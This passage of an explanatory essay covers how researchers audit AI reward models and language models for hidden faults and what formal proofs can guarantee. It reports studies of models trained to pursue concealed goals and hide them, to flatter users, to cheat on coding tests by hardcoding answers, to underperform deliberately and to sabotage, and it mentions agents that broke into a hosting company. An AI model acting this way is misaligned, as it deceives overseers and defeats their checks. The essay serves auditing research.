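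Revel and colleagues found that the reward model contradicted the human choice on 26% of the pairs, although it had trained on them. On 8% of the pairs, the earlier version had agreed with the human choice and the trained version did not. It is unclear how many of these disagreements are the model's mistakes. On pairs where both versions disagreed with the human choice, GPT-4's labels matched that choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs where both agreed with it. Revel and colleagues conclude that ambiguous or noisy human choices explain part of the disagreement. But GPT-4 and the reward model could also be making the same mistakes, as language models often do.

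A regression can only measure features that someone has thought to include, so OpenAI would have needed to include one for goblins. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, reduce this problem by having a language model propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. Their method recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours answers with redundant spacing and answers with made-up content. As far as anyone knows, these errors arose in ordinary training.

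### Reading a network's internal features

Reading the network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes for a particular input, is another way to get leads that nobody thought of in advance. Single activations are hard to interpret because a network can give each concept its own direction, and so represent more concepts than a layer has numbers.

Suppose a layer computes only two numbers, and the network uses the direction (1, 0) for money, (0, 1) for praise and (−1, −1) for animals. An activation of (−2, −2) then represents two units of "animals", but someone who read the numbers separately would take it to mean that the text was about neither money nor praise.

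A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns such directions from a large collection of recorded activations. It turns each activation $h$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$, none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild $h$ by adding up the features' directions in those amounts. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using more features than necessary. In the example, two units of "animals" rebuild (−2, −2) exactly. So do one unit of "money", one of "praise" and three of "animals", but the strengths then add up to 5 instead of 2, so training favours the simpler description.

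A person or a language model has to guess what each of the autoencoder's features stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. If a feature for small mythical creatures were active whenever a reward model's score jumped, an inspector would find the goblins without having thought of them first. It is hard to measure how often this works on natural errors because nobody has a complete list of them, so researchers have planted errors and had inspectors look for them.

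### An auditing game

In 2025, a group that included Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to hide this. Exploiting those biases in effect became the model's own goal. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four teams of people then investigated the model. (A *model organism* is a model deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it.) According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), there were 52 biases, and some teams spent tens of hours on the search.

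Three of the four teams found the hidden goal, and access seems to have made the difference. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model messages and read its replies did not. But only one team had restricted access, so skill or luck could also explain the result. The successful team also had the training data, so it is hard to say how much the parameters contributed. Developers of a value object would usually have both the parameters and the training data.

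The model is a fairly realistic test in one respect. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* notes that leading models are known to exploit reward-model biases, which contributes to sycophancy. Attempts to expose the replicated model through conversation alone have also failed.

To study how much access auditors need, Goyal and colleagues trained small networks as auditors and varied how much access each had. In measuring how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the classifier's internals. In detecting that a developer had swapped in the answer to a different input, internal access was decisive. In detecting lies by four large language models, the first hidden layer that the auditor could read gave most of the benefit of access.

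Outside auditors often have much less access than this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from their report.

### Automated auditors

Unlike people, an automated auditor can repeat an auditing game with no memory of the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

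In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They gave each copy of a 70-billion-parameter language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, deferring to users who are wrong, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some copies on conversations that showed it and others on invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the copies not to confess, which made 56 models in all. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

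With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The table shows how some of the additional tools changed this:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, outside a conversation | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another model writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an existing automated auditor | 30.9% |
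| Altering the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the network. They worked only when another model generated many varied prompts for them, and gave no improvement when the investigator had to write its own prompts. The investigator often didn't use the tools, and never called the raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or alter activations. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points.

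Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. One model was too sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs. It noticed in 8 runs when given features from a sparse autoencoder, some of which concerned regulation and criticism of governments, but in 14 or 15 with three other tools. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was the right clue, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code, since it is harder to think of a hypothesis than to recognise evidence that fits one.

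The investigator was a fairly small model, and a more capable one would probably use the tools better, so the results are weak evidence about what reading activations could eventually achieve. They are better evidence about how hard hidden behaviours are to find now, though this depends heavily on how the tested models were trained. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

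### Comparing with a reference model

An inspector who has an earlier version of the object can look only at what changed. Kocher and colleagues do this with *logits*, the raw scores from which a language model computes the probability of each next word. They run both versions on ordinary web text and subtract the original's logits from the new version's:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

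Here $v$ is a token and $x$ is the text so far. At each position, the program lists the tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists. If training has taught a model about baking, "cake" may rise even in texts unrelated to food.

This can reveal changes that are too small to see in the model's output. If the logit for "goblin" goes up by 2 while the others hardly change, the word becomes about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely. A rise from one in a million to seven in a million would be very hard to find by reading text, but the program detects it at every position. In a test on models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases without anyone specifying what to look for.

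In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) amplify the change so that an ordinary auditor can see it. They planted a preference for owls in one 3-billion-parameter model and a preference for the drink Fanta in another. They stopped the training at a point where each model showed its preference only when asked about the topic, so an auditor who never asked about drinks would not have noticed the preference for Fanta.

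The method freezes the original model, attaches a small *adapter* with about 4 million adjustable numbers, and trains the adapter to make the original imitate the suspect model on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The adapter is too small to reproduce every difference between the two models, so it captures the most consistent ones. Suppose that, on unrelated prompts, the bias raises the logit for "Fanta" by 2 and other effects of training lower it by 2, leaving the word no more likely than before. If the adapter reproduces the consistent rise but misses the scattered changes that cancelled it, the adapted model starts to mention Fanta where it shouldn't.

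Talaei and colleagues ran two automated auditors 30 times each on the original suspect models and on the amplified versions. Petri's detection rate rose from 37% to 70% for owls and from 33% to 100% for Fanta. The AuditBench investigator's rate rose from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta. Another kind of adapter, with more adjustable parameters, worked much worse, and so did retraining the whole model, which is expected if the adapter's small size separates the bias from the rest.

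Both methods need a reference model without the fault. If the reference has the same fault, subtraction removes it from the result. This matters for reward models because Christian and colleagues found that a reward model's rankings depend partly on its base language model, even after accounting for the reward model's benchmark rank. A team computing CEV would have no earlier version to compare with. If the team used people's present values as the reference, it would find differences everywhere, because extrapolation is supposed to change those values.

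An inspector without a reference model needs some idea of what kind of fault to look for. Even with a reference model, Talaei and colleagues had to adjust Petri, which normally tests for harmful behaviour such as deception. They gave it instructions and scoring rules designed for biased preferences, without naming the preference.

### What planted errors can show

Planted errors let researchers measure an inspection's success rate. In principle, researchers can also use them to estimate how many natural errors remain, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted errors match natural ones. Suppose developers plant 20 errors in a reward model, and an inspector finds 15 of them, or three quarters, along with 30 errors that nobody planted. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 40 of them, and 10 remain. If they are only half as easy to find,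 there were about 80, and 50 remain.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small part of a model's internal representations, and the change can be easy to interpret. A natural fault may be more diffuse and have no short description. Each of the 14 planted behaviours can be described in a sentence, because someone had to write it down before training the models. A reward model that slightly misjudges thousands of unrelated things could do as much harm, but there might be no single fault for an investigator to name.

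On the other hand, researchers usually train their models to hide the planted fault. The goblins were easier to find in this respect, because no one had trained GPT-5.1 to hide them.

The way researchers plant an error can also change which tools appear to work. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) started with 80 small published models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original researchers had trained them to imitate example answers, which damaged their general abilities and made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from the unmodified model's. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules by training on pairs of better and worse answers, which did less damage.

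They then tried nine interpretability tools on both versions. One was the *logit lens*, which treats an intermediate layer as the last one and shows which words it would make likely. The logit lens improved more at revealing the rule in models where retraining had restored more general ability. In another set of 19 models, its success correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. A researcher who tested the logit lens only on damaged models might underestimate how useful it is.

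Other training methods can make tools look better than they are. Training on invented documents, for example, can leave obvious traces in the activations. Talaei and colleagues think their adapter worked so well partly because it acts on the model the same way as the method they used to plant the biases, though they report that it also worked in other settings.

Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the trained model's parameters with the original's, which weakens the planted behaviour somewhat but keeps the rest of the model more normal. They also planted biases that a medical model might pick up from its data, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. These are probably a better guide to natural errors than a planted secret love of owls, but researchers still had to think of them first.

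### False alarms and missed faults

A success rate on faulty models means little without a false alarm rate on sound ones. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the investigator gets ten guesses, so a wrong guess is not penalised. In real use, developers would have to investigate every wrong guess.

Some tools produce false alarms. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered a model's activations to make it more honest, the model often admitted to faults that it didn't have. The investigator pursued these and missed the real one, which helps explain why the tool lowered the investigator's success rate. Kocher and colleagues describe another auditing game, in which two of five models deliberately underperformed on some tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

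Repeating an audit makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor has a 5% chance per session of reporting a bias that the model doesn't have, the chance of at least one false report in 30 sessions is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. Talaei and colleagues therefore reported the share of sessions that named the bias, rather than counting a model as caught if any single session did. In a real audit, where nobody knows the topic, even this share is hard to interpret, because the auditor must first decide which of several reported biases to count.

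*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models as well as saboteurs. A person working with an automated auditor identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is a good result, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and two harmless models are very few. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

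The opposite mistake is to read a failed search as evidence that there is nothing to find. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, study this for *linear probes*, simple classifiers used to read an attribute, such as a person's gender, from a network's activations. They describe an auditor who tests a probe on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" and finds that it separates them perfectly. On realistic text, where about 70% of sentences don't mention gender, the same probe does much worse. On 100 sentences with even fewer mentions, it performs at about chance level. The network is the same in all three tests, so the last one failed because it was too weak to detect what the first had found.

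Hai and Li calculate how common a marker must be before a test can detect it. Let $\alpha$ be the share of texts that contain the marker, $n$ the number of texts, and $s$ the distance between the two groups' activations in standard deviations. If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, their threshold comes to

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{5.1}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

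With $s = 1$ and 10,000 texts, the marker must appear in about 5% of them. If it appears in only 1%, the auditor needs about 260,000 texts, because halving the share quadruples the number required. Below the threshold, Hai and Li say, an honest auditor would report the result as "underpowered", not "unbiased". The formula applies only to probes, but any inspection that finds nothing raises the same question of whether it would have found a fault large enough to matter. Planted errors can help answer it, within the limits described above.

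### Questions that are too hard to compute

More data or a better auditor can correct low statistical power, but some questions about a network are hard even for an inspector who knows every parameter and has perfect data. One is whether any input scores above a certain level, which matters a great deal for a value object under optimisation pressure.

This is hard because the simple units in a neural network can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a network can compute any logical formula, giving 1 if the formula is true for a particular input and 0 if it is false. A method that could always tell whether some input makes a network output 1 could therefore tell whether any given logical formula can be made true. This is the satisfiability problem, and in the worst case every known method for solving it takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Most computer scientists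 believe that no fast method exists. A formula with 300 yes-or-no inputs has $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible combinations of input values.

One run of the reward model is enough to check a claim that a certain text gets an absurdly high score, but showing that no such text exists is hard. The result also concerns the worst case, so it rules out a method that works quickly on every network but not methods that work on particular ones. A reward model from ordinary training may be much easier to analyse than a network that encodes a difficult formula.

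In theory, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can deliberately plant defects that no feasible inspection will find, even if the inspector has all the parameters. Goldwasser's group has methods that can repair some of these defects without finding them, but the methods require strong assumptions about the right answers, and nobody can yet justify those assumptions for values. Inspecting a finished value object therefore can't replace knowing who trained it, on what data and with what code.

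## Can mathematical proof rule out errors?

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including inputs so rare that no test would reach them. Engineers have written machine-checked proofs for large programs, such as a compiler and the core of an operating system. Other researchers searched some of these programs for bugs, and their results show fairly precisely which errors a proof removes.

### What a proof establishes

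Suppose a program sorts a list of scores from lowest to highest. It starts with an empty list and inserts each score in turn, just before the first larger one, or at the end if none is larger. A programmer can prove in two steps that the result is always in order, however many scores there are. An empty list is in order because it has no two items to compare, and inserting a score this way into an ordered list keeps it in order.

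The programmer writes the claim and the steps in a formal language, and another program, a *proof checker*, confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. The claim here is that for every list $x$, the items in $\text{sort}(x)$ are in order.

The claim would also be true of a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. The proof would be shorter, and the checker would accept it. The claim omits the condition that the output must contain the same items as the input. Requiring every input item to appear in the output, and every output item to appear in the input, is not enough, since a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would pass. The condition must also require each item to appear the same number of times in both.

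A proof also relies on things that nobody has proved. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) lists these as the specification (the written statement of what the program should do), the tools that check the proof, and the libraries, operating system and hardware that run the program. If all of these are right, the program does what the specification says.

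### Testing a proved compiler

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, such as C, into a processor's instructions. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years looking for compiler bugs with a tool that generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. They reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

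One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its core preserves a program's meaning. Six of the bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code were in its front end, which the proof did not cover. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the translated program evaluated it as false.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit field, which holds numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, and CompCert tried to put −44,432 in it. The description left out this limit because the developers assumed that the next tool in the chain would catch out-of-range numbers, which it did in this case.

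CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations in the version under development in early 2011. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle section, which rearranges programs to make them faster, but they found none in CompCert's. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, although the random test programs contained no text strings, fractional numbers or recursion, so parts of the compiler went untested.

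Their method of comparing compilers also worked better than Knight and Leveson's experiment with students' programs would suggest. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, perhaps because compilers differ greatly in how they represent programs internally.

### Bugs in three proved distributed systems

Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. The rules for keeping the copies consistent, known as protocols, are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers spent more than eight months on the search and found 16 bugs:

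| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols, which had been proved | 0 | – |
| "Shim" code that connects the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A client hides a second command inside a request, and the server executes both |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allows the server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool reports success after the prover has crashed |

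The connecting code is typically only a few hundred lines long. Many of its bugs came from assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, for example, but its servers communicated over one that could lose or repeat messages, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. In Verdi, a function generated from proved code crashed the server if another computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function was logically correct, but it ran out of memory, and the proof did not cover memory use.

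Users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year in four widely used systems without proofs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems are larger and have far more users, but it is still impressive that none of the three proved systems had protocol bugs. They attribute this to redundancy, since a bug in proved code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching gap, whereas a mistake in unproved code can cause a failure by itself.

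Proof would therefore work best against code errors in a value specification. A proof that the combined reward in OpenAI's 2019 project matched the formula on paper would have caught the reversed sign. It would not have caught the labellers' preference for copied summaries, because a proof takes the file of comparisons as given, just as Chapar's proof took the network as given. Nor would a proof catch an error in the theory, because it shows only that the code implements the theory.

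### Proofs of the wrong statement

IronFleet's programmers wrote code to recognise repeated requests. If a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, gets no reply and asks again, the server should add 1 only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the changed program still passed verification. They also proved that IronFleet's specification allowed a single request to leave the counter at any value.

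IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug. They said they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include carrying out each request exactly once. In response, they added a comment to the code. But even the researchers, who had studied the system closely, did not notice the omission at first. A user who read only that the server was "verified" would have been even less likely to notice it.

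Chapar contained a simpler mistake. One of its example programs was meant to confirm that anyone who sees the post announcing a photo can also see the photo. The check tested whether the post, rather than the photo, was empty. An earlier line had already established that the post existed, so the check could never fail.

One program in IronFleet's tools read only the first of the verifier's messages. If the prover crashed, the crash report came second, so the program missed it and reported no errors. The prover packaged with IronFleet did crash, because the package contained incompatible libraries. As a result, the tools accepted any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. Developers can detect this fault by giving the verifier a false claim and checking that it reports an error.

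Fonseca and colleagues also automated the search for omissions. Their tool makes random changes that disable parts of a program and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification does not require whatever the change removed. The tool was able to disable the handling of repeated requests in three IronFleet functions without failing verification, after an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third. Developers could use the same method on the code for a value specification, for example by disabling the part that deals with pain and checking whether any proof fails.

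IronFleet's programmers knew what a server is for, so they handled repeated requests even though the specification didn't require it. These attempt counts suggest that a machine writing both the program and the proof could omit this feature. An automated search that keeps whatever the checker accepts needed only a few thousand random changes to find programs that passed without it. Even if a machine's proof is correct, people still have to read the statement it proves and work out whether it matches what they meant.

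### Metaethical.AI

A few researchers have tried to write a complete value specification in formal terms. Their text is short enough to read because it defines a calculation whose result would be people's values, instead of listing the values themselves.

June Ku's Metaethical.AI is code for such a calculation, written in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) explains that the code assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it.

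For each brain, the code looks for a *decision algorithm*, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of nerve cells. The description has to match the brain's physical behaviour, so translating a brain state into beliefs and preferences and then working out the decision must give the same result as letting the brain run and translating what it does. Many descriptions could pass this test, so the code favours those that summarise the brain's behaviour most compactly and make its beliefs coherent and its choices rational.

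In Yudkowsky's example, Fred chooses box A because he thinks it contains the diamond. "Fred wants box A" and "Fred wants the diamond" both explain this choice. But Ku's code uses the brain's responses to all possible inputs, including one where someone tells Fred that the diamond is in box B. Only "Fred wants the diamond" explains why he would then switch boxes.

The code next works out what Fred would value by his own standards. People have views about how to decide what to value, which Ku calls *higher-order* criteria. The code simulates all the ways Fred could continue from his present state and combines the values he would end up with. According to the outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (Ku, 2019), a continuation counts for more if it is likely, if Fred's decisions in it satisfy his higher-order criteria, and if his values have not changed for unrelated reasons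 such as noise or bias. Finally, the code restates everyone's values as preferences about events in the world so that it can compare them, then combines these preferences into a single ranking.

Nobody could run this code on a real brain, even with a perfect scan. The code would need the brain's response to every possible sequence of inputs, and there are far too many to try. It also uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, which is uncomputable. A computer can find shorter programs, but no general method can tell when it has found the shortest. Ku says a finite approximation could replace this component and the rest should be computable in principle, though the time required may be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

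About 42% of the code's procedures had an automated test, and Ku says these were mostly the easier ones. The tests uncovered bugs, most of them minor in the sense that a sympathetic programmer could probably work out what the code was meant to do. Ku expects any bugs in the untested parts to be fairly minor too. But a computer would run the code as written, including bugs that are minor in this sense, such as a reversed sign.

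Readers can still find errors without running anything. One reader pointed out that Ku's method ranked outcomes but did not measure how much better one was than another, so it could not handle risk. Suppose outcomes A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0. B is then better than a coin toss between A and C, which is worth 5. If B scores 1 instead, the ranking is the same but the coin toss is better. Ku agreed and planned to rank gambles as well as outcomes. An automatic *type check*, which confirms that each procedure receives the kind of object it needs, could have found this gap if another procedure had required a score for a gamble.

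The same reader noticed that the combined ranking depends on how one divides the world into outcomes. For example, suppose the distance between two people is the number of pairs they rank in opposite order. Ann ranks three outcomes ABC, Bob ranks them ACB, and Cleo ranks them BAC, so Ann is at distance 1 from both Bob and Cleo. If C is listed as two outcomes, C₁ and C₂, which everyone agrees are the same, Ann and Bob disagree about both B and C₁ and B and C₂. Their distance is now 2, while Ann and Cleo are still at distance 1. A compromise that minimises distances could therefore change even though nobody's values have changed. Ku replied that the initial version takes the division into outcomes as given.

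Other critics questioned the theory itself. One asked how the code would distinguish a distortion of someone's values from a part of their character, since the same tendency may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku defines a distortion as any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria. This definition is precise, but applying it depends on correctly identifying those criteria in a brain.

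In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (Ku, 2021), a critic compared people to thermostats. The same metal spring can switch on a heater or an air conditioner, so nobody can tell from the spring alone whether the thermostat is for heating or cooling. Ku answered that brains differ from simple devices because they reason about the causes of their sensations, which lets their thoughts refer to things outside them. The critic then asked who the "better explanation" of a brain is better for. A being that could predict every nerve cell would not need to mention beliefs or wants, so the physics alone may not determine which description is correct.

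Another critic preferred Paul Christiano's earlier proposal because it assumes less about what morality is. Ku replied that Christiano's proposal simulates the whole person, biases included, and so may produce people who stagnate or slowly go mad. Ku also suggested checking whether the theory in the code matches people's concept of "ought", and having the AI show its reasoning. The first check is only partly independent, because reading that concept out of a brain would require a theory of how brains represent concepts. If the check used the theory in the code, it could repeat any mistake in that theory.

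### QACI

Tamsin Leake's QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") defines what a particular person would have written in answer to a question, and leaves it to that person to define values.

Before the AI starts pursuing its goal, a user receives a file of random data, thinks for a day and sends back a reply. The random file is the "question". The AI's goal refers to the reply the user would have sent if the file had contained something else. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, write this as mathematics in roughly the following steps:

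1. Consider all possible universes that a computer could in principle simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones.
2. In each universe, look for the question file and for two other large files that help to identify the right place and time. These might include the AI's code and a copy of Wikipedia.
3. Find a pair of programs, one that separates the question file from everything else in the world and one that puts a different file of the same length in its place.
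4. Insert a real question, such as "return a good scoring of actions", and follow the altered world forward until the user's answer appears.
5. Read the answer as a formula that gives every possible action a score, and average the scores over all the universes and file locations considered.

The AI then has to guess which action scores highest. The user can answer by requesting further questions, so a day's thought could become a long process of reflection.

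*Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, published by the research organisation where Leake worked, argues that a goal stated in human concepts may break when an AI revises its picture of the world. A file of bits is easier to define exactly than a diamond or a happy person. The essay proposes finding a goal that would lead an imaginary calculator with unlimited power to act well, and then building a real AI that comes close enough. A proof about the formula would apply only to the imaginary calculator, so somebody would still have to show that the real AI's guesses were good.

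Nobody can compute the formula, because it adds up results over infinitely many possible universes and programs. Parts of it are also missing. The user's answers need a digital signature so that the calculation can identify them, and Leake and Persson assume that this signature comes from a function that people can compute but the AI can't, even with "superintelligently clever tricks". They suggest that computing it might require a quantum computer, but they do not provide the function. A proof could assume that such a function exists, but its conclusion would then be only as secure as that assumption.

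Small cases can still reveal problems. Suppose the world is the string 1011 0010 1011 and the question is 1011, which appears twice. The user might read the first copy, while the second is a backup. If the calculation replaces the backup, the user never sees the new question, and the reply is unrelated to it. Leake and Persson worry about a hostile version of this, in which someone creates copies of the file to capture the calculation. Their formula is meant to prevent this by selecting the matching world closest in time.

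An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, concedes that a program for extracting the file would return "garbage" in the vast majority of other worlds. The hope is that correct cases will agree with one another and outweigh the noise. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one case in 1,000 is correct and the others are spread evenly over a million wrong answers, the right answer gets about 1,000 times as much weight as any wrong one. But if 1% of the cases all find the same wrong file, that file's answer gets ten times as much weight as the right one. A theorem would therefore have to cover how the errors are distributed as well as how common they are.

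Commenters on Orthogonal's essay asked to see the method solve an easier problem first, such as getting an AI to make as many diamonds as possible. An Orthogonal researcher replied that this would be harder, because someone would have to define diamonds in terms of physics. The researcher added that QACI had changed to score actions instead of whole worlds, so that a weaker AI could use it to produce something modest, such as written advice.

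Another commenter objected that morality depends on fuzzy recognition that no simple formula can capture. This is less of a problem for QACI because the formula only has to find the user, who makes the fuzzy judgements. But the user's judgement then becomes part of the specification, so even a flawless proof that the formula returns what the user would have written would not show that the answer is wise.

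### Guaranteed Safe AI

A less ambitious use of proof is to specify only what a system must not do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

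For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar. The safety specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day to be below one in a million. A doctor could read that requirement and judge whether it is the right one, but could not do the same with the billions of parameters in a reward model.

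The certificate is about the model, so its value depends on how well the model matches reality. Let $\varepsilon$ be the proved risk in the model, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the model's probability for any event and the real probability. Then

$$\text{real risk} \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million but the model's error $\delta$ can be one percentage point, perhaps because the model leaves out the effect of alcohol, the proof guarantees only that the real risk is at most about 1%. Improving the proof hardly changes this figure. Reducing $\delta$ requires observing real patients, which has the same limits as testing. An insulin pump is also an easier case than an AI that advises a government, because nobody has a comparably accurate world model for the latter.

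Finding such a proof for a large neural network may be impractical. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an untrusted AI could search for one and a small, well-tested program could check it. Interactive proofs extend this idea.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much assurance it gives. For the safety specification, the scale runs from no specification to a full value specification, which covers everything people might want in every situation. A narrow specification is easier to read and check, but a system can satisfy it and still cause any harm the specification doesn't mention, just as the empty list satisfied the first definition of sorting. A broader specification rules out more of these harms but is harder to read, and a full value specification is the hardest.

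## Can a stronger but untrusted system help with the checking?

In an *interactive proof*, a weak checker (the *verifier*) questions a more capable system (the *prover*) whose answers it doesn't trust. Each question can depend on earlier answers, which lets the verifier catch false claims about things far too large for it to read.

### A dispute over a billion entries

Suppose a specification defines the harm of a policy as the sum of $2^{30}$ entries (about a billion), one for each small effect. A judge reading one entry per second would need 34 years. Two AI systems have read every entry and state different totals.

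The judge asks each system for the totals of the two halves and checks that they add up to the overall total that system gave. Since the overall totals differ, the systems must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about and repeats the process on it. After 30 rounds a single entry remains, and the judge looks it up.

A table with eight entries takes three rounds. The entries are 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, which add up to 31. System A outputs 31 and system B outputs 32.

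| Round | Entries in dispute | A's totals for the halves | B's totals for the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 | 9 and 22 | 9 and 23 |
| 2 | 5, 9, 2, 6 | 14 and 8 | 14 and 9 |
| 3 | 2, 6 | 2 and 6 | 2 and 7 |

The judge finds that the last entry is 6 and accepts A's total. B could have put the extra 1 somewhere else but could not have left it out, because a wrong total means that at least one half is wrong. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) proves that a version of this method always gives the right total if one of the systems is honest and knows the entries.

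If both systems state the same wrong total, the judge has no dispute to follow. This could easily happen, since language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Canetti and colleagues think the method should also work without an altruistic system, as long as the two self-interested systems have opposite goals. They note that a related protocol is already used commercially to reward competing parties for telling the truth.

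The judge must also be able to assess whichever entry remains. A dishonest system chooses where to put its error, so it can choose an entry that the judge is likely to get wrong. If the judge assesses 99.9% of the entries correctly, the system still has about a million others to choose from.

### Checking a trained model with one prover

With only one system, nobody disputes its claims, so the verifier needs some evidence of its own. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) considers a client who pays a company to train a model. Cryptographers can already prove that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, but that wouldn't help the client if the company used skewed data or if training ran as intended and still produced a poor model.

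The client therefore collects a small number of correctly labelled examples and tries to establish that

$$L(h) \le \min_{f} L(f) + \varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is the share of cases that a model gets wrong, $h$ is the company's model, $f$ is any model of the same kind, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The client can estimate $L(h)$ from a few examples, however large the model is. But if the estimate is 15%, the client can't tell whether that is the best a model of this kind can do or whether another one would be wrong only 2% of the time.

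The company can sometimes prove that nothing much better exists. Suppose the models are rules that approve a café plan if its expected revenue reaches some cut-off. The company shows that 14% of all plans are good ones with revenue below \$40,000, and that another 14% are bad ones with revenue above \$60,000. A cut-off of \$40,000 or more rejects all those good plans, and a lower cut-off approves all those bad ones. Every such rule is therefore wrong at least 14% of the time, so an error rate of 15% is close to the best. The client only has to check the two percentages on a random sample.

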